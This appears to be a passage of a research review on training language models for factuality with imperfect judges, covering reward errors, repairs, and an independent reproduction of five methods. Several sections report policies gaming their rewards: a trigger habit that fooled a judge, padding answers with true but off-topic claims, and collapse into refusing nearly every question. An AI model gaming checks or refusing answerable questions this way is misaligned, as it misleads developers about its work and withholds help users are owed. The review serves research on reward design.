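Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also used a set of prepared explanations to measure how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored them too high or too low on average. In the original runs, judges that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage for the same rate of wrong preferences. In ten further runs with the padding-blind judge, the policy always finished below one trained on the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven runs, but the size of the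 damage did not replicate.

A language-model judge did no harm in this setting, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. A program then compared those features with the correct ones, so the judge did not have to assess whether the reasons were true.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Plesner and colleagues' paper, whose title seems to contradict the reports of collapse, tested a different kind of error. Its errors were random and changed from one encounter to the next, so no response could reliably earn an undeserved reward. Plesner and colleagues say they did not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges, the outcome depended heavily on the judge, with a best score of 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single run.

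Persistent reward errors don't cause collapse on their own either. Zhang's tests accepted the same wrong programs throughout without causing collapse, because the policy had no general way to produce more of them. In the "python" runs, a single habit worked on every problem and replaced the calculation that would have given the right answer.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang in which the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A reward model that shares the policy's false beliefs, for example about a botanist, would make similar errors.

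Even random errors can greatly reduce performance in some set-ups. Gupta and Joshi report losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping. They also warn that 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Improvement in a Qwen model trained with a faulty judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge was good enough.

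A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims has most of the dangerous properties, since its errors persist and apply across many prompts. Yet the policy Kang and colleagues trained with their standard reward model improved on supervised fine-tuning, which looks more like a plateau than a collapse. The comparison is only suggestive without a curve of accuracy over training.

### Repairs without new evidence about the truth

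The simplest repair is to make scores coarser. In group relative policy optimisation, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. If a judge gives two equally accurate drafts 7.9 and 8.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 2 and 12. Rounding both scores to 8 removes the false preference.

Cai and colleagues note that many developers round rewards to 0 or 1 to make a judge harder to exploit. This can remove small errors but not large ones. Every reward in Egashira and colleagues' experiments was already 0 or 1, and the policy still collapsed. Under the scheme of +2 and −3, a false acceptance raises the reward by 5 points, which most rounding would not remove.

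Coarse scores can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision and ignored the reasons, nearly every response received the maximum score. In 137 of 150 training steps, all responses in each group had the same score, so the policy had no learning signal. Its true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it began.

Another option is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and the developer combines their scores, for example by taking the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste and colleagues (2024) and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). *Helping or Herding?* concludes in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Both studies concern learned reward models,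 not artificial random flips.

Eisenstein and colleagues included a factual-consistency task, in which the judge assesses whether a summary agrees with its source document. This task is closer to factuality than arithmetic is, but the judge has the evidence in its input, so the task doesn't test whether several reward models can make up for information that all of them lack.

An ensemble can only remove errors that its members don't share. Suppose three fact judges each accept 30% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones, and a claim gains 1 point if all three accept it and loses 1.5 points otherwise. If their errors are independent, the ensemble accepts only 2.7% of false claims but rejects 27% of true ones. A claim then needs an 82% chance of being true to have a positive expected reward, up from 50% with one judge. If all three judges were built on the same pretrained model and overrate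 the same unfamiliar claims, the ensemble changes almost nothing.

Gupta and Joshi report mixed results for methods that account for shared errors when combining judges. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study, combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent votes. Neither study trained a policy with the combined judge.

### Repairs that use known errors or a true reward

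If a developer knows how often the judge errs, a correction can remove the errors' average effect on the reward. For a right-or-wrong reward, the correction subtracts the false-acceptance rate from the judge's score, then divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false-rejection rate of 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Wrong answers then average 0 and right answers 1, as they would under a perfect judge. When the judge is barely better than chance, the division makes individual scores very large and training noisy.

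Cai and colleagues tested this correction and a more stable one that needs only the false-rejection rate. They estimated that rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the more stable correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the judge rejected right answers in certain formats, but the gains with real judges were 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

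Correcting the reward is difficult for factual claims because the judge's error rate depends on how familiar the subject is. Suppose a judge never rejects a true claim and accepts 30% of false claims overall, but 70% of those about obscure people. For claims about obscure people, a correction based on the 70% rate would keep the +2 for an accepted claim and raise the penalty for a rejected one from 3 points to 14.7, so that a false claim loses the intended 3 points on average. A correction based on the overall rate of 30% would raise the penalty to only 5.1, and any guess about an obscure person with more than a 7% chance of being right would still earn a positive reward on average.

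Retraining the judge targets particular errors rather than average error rates. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted empty and other meaningless answers. Researchers searched for phrases that fooled it and trained it to reject them. The average number of false acceptances across ten runs of reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses seen before. The researchers then searched again and found new phrases that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

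The choice of which errors to fix also matters. Li and colleagues compared repairs that removed equal numbers of wrong answers from those the judge accepted, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points in accuracy. The best repairs targeted mistakes that the model already made on many prompts. To apply this to a fact judge, a developer would check the policy's current biographies against documents, look for kinds of invented claims that recur across people, and add those labelled examples to the reward model's training data. Kang and colleagues collected such labels once, before reinforcement learning, and no experiment described here repeats the step as the policy changes.

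The last repair, which Egashira and colleagues tested on their exploitable errors, replaces the judge with the true reward on some training steps. Using the true reward on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

Even when the repair worked, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty judge then accepted every answer and provided no signal, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the true reward. If the developer later stopped using the true reward, the judge's scores would not discourage wrong answers that contained the trigger.

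For biographies, the closest substitute for a true reward is a check against documents, and the faster checkers can do this for every response. Where only some responses can be checked, the choice of prompts may matter as much as their number. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model was rewarded for matching its own majority vote, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if researchers targeted particular problems, but not if they chose them at random.

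## Training runs with factuality rewards checked against evidence

Checkers that consult documents are now fast enough to score every response in a training run, so a judge no longer has to rely on what its parameters store about a subject such as Ilse Varnholt. In an early attempt, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions about images and gave its reward model captions and correct answer options alongside each response. They reported that the extra facts made the reward model harder to exploit. A text model needs evidence on whatever subject a user raises, and recent training runs take it from web search, Wikipedia or answer keys.

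Checking claims against evidence helps only when the documents mention the claim, and a policy can still earn reward for true statements that don't answer the question. Most of these runs changed both the reward formula and the judge, so it is hard to tell which change reduced hallucination.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using group relative policy optimisation, with VeriScore checking each response against search results. Their reward for a well-formed response is

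F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of checkable claims, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds support for. W is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, because a policy trained on precision alone might learn to state only one safe fact. The third rewards relevance and general quality. In an early run, the policy answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law, which scored well on precision and detail.

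This reward treats guesses differently from the scheme of +2 and −3. If we ignore the last two terms, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of acceptance exceeds F ÷ (T + 1), the response's current score. If nine of ten claims about a famous botanist are supported, another claim needs an 82% chance of acceptance. If only two of five claims about Varnholt are supported, it needs 33%. The reward therefore encourages more guessing on subjects where the policy is already doing badly. "I don't know" contains no claims and earns zero from this term, so a response with even one accepted claim scores higher on it.

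The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
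| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main published result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims, comes from the run that rewarded only precision and relevance, with the weight on the detail term, λ, set to zero. At least one attempt to reproduce similar gains has failed, as the next section explains.

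Even when precision was the only reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the feared collapse into short answers did not happen. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it gives fully supported responses a higher score when they contain more claims. A response whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91.

Irrelevance was the larger problem. Adding the detail term without the relevance term improved both precision and detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the policy had padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. VeriScore could have judged all of these statements correctly. If a factuality reward counts true claims but doesn't measure whether they answer the user's question, a policy can exploit it even when the verifier accepts no false claims.

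Relevance training recovered the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Every run in the table used the same fact checker, so the recovery came from the reward's design and not from fewer judge errors. The 23.1-point gain in precision is harder to attribute. Nearly 11 of those points came from supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own most accurate responses, before reinforcement learning began. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also didn't train a policy against a fact judge that had no search results, so their runs cannot show how much the evidence contributed.

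They compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of response pairs instead of new responses from the policy. Direct preference optimisation reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Its pairs reflected precision alone, so it is fairer to compare it with the precision-only run, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Learning from new responses has a smaller advantage in that comparison.

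Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own faster version of VeriScore, which uses different language models, and kept the original for the final evaluation. This guards against a policy that exploits one model's quirks, but not against faults that both versions share. No human checked the results.

### One contradiction and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler method, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A response receives a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of documents, and 0 otherwise.

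The researchers began with real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and kept those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts. They used each recorded answer as a search query, saved up to ten web pages, and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages for each response, and Qwen3 32B compared the response with those passages in a single pass.

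The policy's drafts may contain details that weren't in the recorded answer, and the saved pages may not mention them because they were found by searching for that answer. The verifier's instructions are to give full marks to information that the pages neither support nor contradict. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the reward as requiring a response to be entirely correct, but in practice it requires only that the saved pages don't contradict the response.

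They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and 4B, and compared the binary reward with two others: a general quality rating from 0 to 10, and the share of claims supported under VeriScore, with the saved pages replacing live search. The table gives the results for the 8B model. Long-form hallucination is the share of unsupported claims, and short-form hallucination is the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to general instructions.

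| Reward | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training with a reward for general quality made long answers less factual. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a response's quality rating by only 0.1 points. The judge had no documents, but it also rated general quality rather than factuality, so the result can't show what effect a factuality judge without documents would have had.

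VeriScore and the binary reward reduced long-form hallucination by similar amounts on the 8B model. The main difference there was in usefulness, with AlpacaEval scores falling 12.5 points after VeriScore training and 0.8 points after binary training. On the 4B model, the binary reward reduced hallucination more, from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore.

That comparison doesn't test the full reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, because the VeriScore baseline apparently lacked a relevance term. The baseline resembles their precision-only run, which also produced answers that people would probably like less. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general abilities, while their other runs typically lasted 2,000.

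On biographies, the 8B model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after binary training, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 unsupported claims per biography and almost no supported ones. With +2 for each supported claim and −3 for each unsupported one, its average score would have risen from −46 to about +2.

### Why the binary reward discourages padding

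Under the binary reward, adding a claim can never raise the score. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the documents, a response with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims earns it 21% of the time. The lenient verifier would wrongly accept an invented university post that no page mentions under either scheme. This leaves the binary score unchanged but adds 2 points under the +2 and −3 scheme, which therefore rewards the policy for producing more such claims.

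The reward penalised only contradicted claims, but unsupported claims fell sharply. This may be because the policy has no access to the saved pages, so it can't predict which made-up claims they will contradict. Each made-up claim therefore risks a penalty and brings no benefit.

Because of the same property, an empty answer, a vague one and "I don't know" all earn 1, just as a correct answer does. The reward gives no incentive to be informative, so Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to supply one. In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, removing the wrong answers leaves it correct 97% of the time. If the starting model is almost never correct, the trained model mostly abstains.

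Results on short questions fit this account. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The percentages below are calculated from the published error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

| Response | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
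| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |

Most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. When the instructions required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge. However, it withheld some answers it would have got right.

In a separate test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 was too weak: the policy earned its reward through brief, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this.

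Those settings are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the values given are 0.001 for Qwen3 8B, which kept its AlpacaEval score, and 0.003 for Qwen3 4B. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't name the model in the separate test. The two accounts conflict if it was the 8B model, but agree if it was the 4B model, which would then have needed a stronger penalty than the larger one. Either way, the right setting seems to lie close to a failing one, so a developer with another model would have to search for it.

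Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three intermediate rewards. The first gave 1 when VeriScore rated at least about half of a response's claims as supported. The second gave the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The third had the binary reward's verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, using the same documents. All three led to less useful answers than the binary reward. With the second, the policy raised its share of uncontradicted claims by adding true but less relevant ones, so ignoring undocumented claims is not enough to keep answers useful. With the third, the policy learned the styles that the verifier rated highly.

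These tests make reward design the best explanation for the preserved usefulness. They don't show that the binary reward's verifier made fewer errors than VeriScore, since Chen, Asai and colleagues did not report error rates for either. The researchers also did not report a run with the same verifier and 0/1 reward but no documents, which would measure what the evidence contributes.

### When the documents say nothing

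VeriScore checks whether the evidence supports a claim, while the binary reward checks whether the evidence contradicts the response. They agree whenever the documents either confirm or contradict what is claimed. Suppose the saved pages about Varnholt say she was born in 1887 and died in Odense, but don't discuss her employment or her work on mosses.

| Claim | True? | Documents | Support check | Contradiction check |
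|---|---|---|---|---|
| She died in Odense | Yes | Support it | Accepts | Accepts |
| She was born in 1891 | No | Contradict it | Rejects | Rejects |
| She catalogued Faroese mosses | Yes | Silent | Rejects | Accepts |
| She taught in Copenhagen | No | Silent | Rejects | Accepts |

Neither check can distinguish true from false on the last two claims. A support check treats both as wrong and a contradiction check treats both as right, which is how Kang and colleagues' two extreme reward models behaved on unfamiliar questions. Evidence leaves a judge fewer claims to guess about, but the developer still has to choose a default for the rest.

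The choice between a support check and a contradiction check can affect a large share of claims. Of the 320 claims that Song, Kim and Iyyer's annotators checked, a perfect support check would have accepted 55%, and a perfect contradiction check would have accepted more than 97%. The proportions will differ with other models and subjects, but they suggest that a contradiction check catches few errors when it relies on ordinary web evidence.

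Each default is risky with the wrong reward formula. With a contradiction check, rewarding every accepted claim would encourage the policy to invent details about people whom the web barely covers. With a support check, penalizing every rejected claim would teach it to omit true details about the same people. The second problem is already visible in VeriScore's errors, nearly all of which were false rejections in the audit by Amatya and colleagues.

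The binary reward reduces the first risk because extra claims add no reward, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose the starting model writes two kinds of biography of an obscure botanist, one short and accurate and the other full of invented details that no page mentions. Both earn 1, so training on this prompt doesn't change their relative probabilities, though training on other prompts might. A support check would favour the short biography.

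The evaluation of the binary reward used a support check, which counts undocumented inventions as errors, so the lenient training check does not explain the fall in hallucination. But the biographies and other long-form tests covered subjects on which the evaluators had documents. They provide little evidence about prompts like those that Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded for having fewer than three pages.

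### Collecting the evidence before training

Another way to avoid penalising true details is to work out in advance which facts the model can state correctly, then reward it for stating them. Li, Wang and colleagues used this approach for their truthfulness reward model. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the pretrained model, extracted the claims, and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. They then filtered the supported claims for importance and duplication, which left a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt.

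During reinforcement learning, the policy received three rewards. The first was the share of checklist facts it stated correctly. The second was the number of those facts it stated correctly, divided by the number it either stated correctly or contradicted. The third was the average score from the truthfulness reward model, which scored each claim from 0 to 1 without documents. If the pretrained model had mentioned Varnholt's mosses in a sample and Wikipedia confirmed it, the policy would gain by including them. Only the reward model would score claims outside the checklist.

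Building these resources took about 20 hours. Scoring then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that checked claims against documents throughout.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained the truthfulness reward model on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, leaving out claims for which Wikipedia had too little information. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the omitted claims made up 17% of all extracted claims, while refuted claims made up only 4%. The reward model was therefore not trained on most of the claims that lacked support, and the omitted claims probably include many about obscure subjects.

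Li, Wang and colleagues also adjusted the training set so that supported claims outnumbered refuted ones two to one. If that ratio also held for unfamiliar claims, Kang and colleagues' hypothesis implies that new unfamiliar claims would score about 0.67 whether true or not. The real figure may be lower, because a model's claims on unfamiliar subjects are more often wrong.

The reward models were right 82% to 83% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. If the reported F1 score treats "supported" as the positive class, the published scores for the 14B version imply that it accepted about 21% of refuted claims and rejected about 12% of supported ones. The test sets also excluded claims on which Wikipedia had too little information.

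The next table shows the results of training Qwen2.5 14B with the rewards separately and together. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32, and the win rate is against the starting model.

| Reward | Precision, biographies (%) | Precision, LongWiki (%) | Recall, LongWiki (%) | Win rate, LongFact (%) |
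|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

The truthfulness reward model raised precision by far the most when used alone, even though it had no documents during training and made many errors. That run also had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy could change. A learned judge can thus provide a useful signal without live evidence, at least when its labels come from checked claims by the same pretrained model. Precision rose largely because the policy said less. Averaging the scores encourages this, because a single safe claim scores better than the same claim followed by several less certain ones.

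Combining the rewards restored the detail but lost about 60% of the gain in LongWiki precision from using the truthfulness model alone. The judges stayed the same and only their weights changed, so the better balance came from reward design. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a better or worse truthfulness model, so we don't know how much of the underlying gain depended on low error rates.

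The comparison with live evidence had no clear winner. When training began from the pretrained model, a reward based on live FActScore checks reached 54.8% on biographies, compared with 61.2% for the combined reward. When training began from a version already fine-tuned to reason, live checks reached 57.6% and the combined reward 55.7%. The FActScore reward measured only precision, so the runs differed in more than their source of evidence.

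Two details make the biography scores less reliable. The same language model, using the same copy of Wikipedia, labelled the reward model's training claims and graded the biographies, so mistakes shared by both steps could inflate the scores, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The truthfulness reward also rose from 0.85 to 0.95 during the combined run, while external checks supported between 35% and 70% of the trained policy's claims on four test sets. The test prompts may be harder than the training prompts, and the reward isn't a calibrated probability, but a gap that large is consistent with a reward model that scores claims too highly.

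### A separate reward for "I don't know"

Short factual questions allow a cleaner test because the judge can compare each answer with an answer key and no longer has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge with a three-valued reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared it with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

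With the three-valued reward, an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining when p is above 0.5. With the two-valued reward, answering beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. In group relative policy optimisation with the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above the group's mean whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents with each question. In the last row below, a fixed rule replaces the language model that compared answers with the answer key. That row's figures for correct answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores.

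| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Three-valued reward, rule-based judge | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |

The three-valued reward produced half as many wrong answers as the two-valued one, with accuracy less than four points lower. Both runs used the same kind of judge and the same training questions, so this improvement comes from the reward's design. The three-valued policy also gave far fewer wrong answers than the untrained model, whichever of three language models graded them. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%.

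The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the policy becomes. If abstaining earns −0.5, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 25%. If it earns 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Wei and colleagues tried both values. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% at −0.5 to 15.8% at 0.5, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 33.7%.

Wei and colleagues also tested a reward tied more directly to what the model knows. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Abstaining on those questions earned 1 instead of 0. This gave slightly worse results on average across four question sets. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed. Any measure of knowledge taken before training could have this problem, including Li, Wang and colleagues' checklist.

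The run with the rule-based judge kept everything else the same, including the reward. The policy abstained on nearly every question and got almost none right. Wei and colleagues conclude that the language model gives a finer signal than the rule. A likely cause is that the rule rejected correct answers, as happens with answer-matching rules in mathematics, but Wei and colleagues don't report its error rate.

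If the judge rejects a share b of correct answers, answering is worthwhile only when p(1 − b) is above 0.5, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Rejecting 30% of correct answers raises the threshold for p from 50% to 71%. Rejecting half makes abstaining at least as good as answering on every question, even those the model is certain to get right. The three-valued reward made the policy far more sensitive to these false rejections because it scores abstaining above a wrong answer. The two-valued reward scores them the same, so it would not have caused the policy to collapse into abstention.

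## An independent reproduction of five factuality methods

The developers measured the gains in those training runs in their own experiments, each with its own base model, prompts and scoring. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods, first as close to each original experiment as they could get and then on one shared model with shared tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and on the shared tests, the trained models did almost no better than the untrained one. They blame rewards that favour length, format or brevity, which is a different fault from a judge's mistakes about truth. Some of their training runs were much shorter than the originals, so the study is better evidence about rewards and scoring than about how well each method can work.

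### What each method rewards

One of the five methods is that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which the study calls FactGRPO. It rewards precision and relevance, while the other four reward different things.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual prompts, so that training does not introduce facts the model lacks. It then applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of responses, preferring the one with the larger share of correct facts, and adds other pairs in which the preferred response follows instructions better.

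*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels a response as good if its combined score for precision and recall passes a threshold, and a sentence as good if evidence supports all its claims. Training makes good responses and sentences more probable, then the updated model generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao et al., 2025) uses group relative policy optimisation to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model earns extra reward for using the right format and for the share of factual claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

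*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each question, uses them to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it answers, and puts the estimate in the prompt. A learned reward model then gives one point for matching the answer key, plus between −2 and +2 points depending on the estimate.

### Rebuilding the original experiments

The table compares published and reproduced results. F1 combines precision and recall, as in VeriScore. SimpleQA is a set of short, difficult factual questions with an answer key.

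| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography precision over standard training (points) | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1 (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions (%) | 1.9 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 5.7 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision (%) | 25.9 to 47.1 | 35.8 to 36.9 |
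| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| FAITH | Gain in precision from reinforcement learning (points) | 1.2 | 0.3 |

In the reproduction, FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies by about half as much as originally published, and its answers became less helpful. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and the original AlpacaEval judge was no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for both. They can't tell how much of the drop in helpfulness comes from the substitutes.

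FactAlign gave mixed results. The model that Huang and Chen released beat its starting model by 2.7 points, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The model that Amatya and colleagues retrained got worse, but they had left out the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen mix into training. When Huang and Chen left out those data, their score also fell slightly, from 61.7 to 61.3, and the model often repeated itself. The failed retraining is therefore consistent with the original paper. Most of the published gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per response doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose by only about 2 points.

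KnowRL's training depended heavily on the learning rate and on the supervised stage that should precede it. The released configuration sets the learning rate to ten times the published value. Runs that used this rate or skipped the supervised stage ended with the policy refusing 97% to 100% of questions. With the published settings and the supervised stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The reward makes this collapse possible because an answer with probability p of being right receives an average of 3p − 1 points from the correctness term, while a refusal always receives 1. Refusing therefore scores higher when p is below two-thirds.

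For FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. Average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80.

The reproduction omitted FAITH's last stage, in which another model corrects the answers using Wikipedia passages. This version showed a small gain on two of four question sets. The policy almost never refused a question, although the estimates of its knowledge marked between 17% and 56% of each set as unknown.

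Dong and colleagues' formula probably explains this. The amount between −2 and +2 depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer to that question. A guess sometimes matches the answer key and a refusal never does, so the reward never favours refusing, however little the model knows.

### One model and one set of tests

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods. They used low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions (which invite common misconceptions), about 490 biographies, and about 250 factual requests from AlpacaEval (known as Alpaca-Fact). GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore checked the long ones. A language model removed claims that did not address the prompt, and the last two columns give scores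 after this filter. All columns except the number of claims are percentages, and the share of wrong SimpleQA answers is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, right | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision, filtered | F1, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
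| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

Amatya and colleagues found only two significant improvements over the untrained model across the four tests, both in biography scores after relevance filtering.

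FactGRPO raised filtered F1 by 1.7 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The score depends on K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall, which Amatya and colleagues had set at 20. When they raised K to 23, the gain was no longer significant.

FAITH raised filtered precision by 8.9 points, but its biographies were single sentences averaging 0.4 supported claims. The filter removes off-topic claims, which lowers the untrained model's precision, but FAITH's answers contained almost none. F1, which also penalizes missing information, fell to 3.6%.

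Some methods did worse than no training. KnowRL's precision on biographies fell by 7 points. FactGRPO answered 18 more SimpleQA questions correctly than the untrained model, but 380 more incorrectly. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25.

Those TruthfulQA losses appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. After this supervised stage, FactGRPO scored 23.6% and FAITH 16.5%, almost the same as their final scores. In the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision by less than 3 points. None of these changes was significant. Amatya and colleagues suggest that supervised training had already set the format and length of the answers.

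### True answers to the wrong question

In one test, a FactGRPO policy was prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it might not have any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The response scored 0.93 on the precision term, which is always below 1. It came from a first run without the relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1, so an off-topic answer loses little even when the term is included.

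Supported but off-topic claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biography responses, and responses with more of them tended to earn higher rewards. VeriScore can score all of these claims correctly, so the fault is in the developer's choice of what to reward, not a reward-model hallucination.

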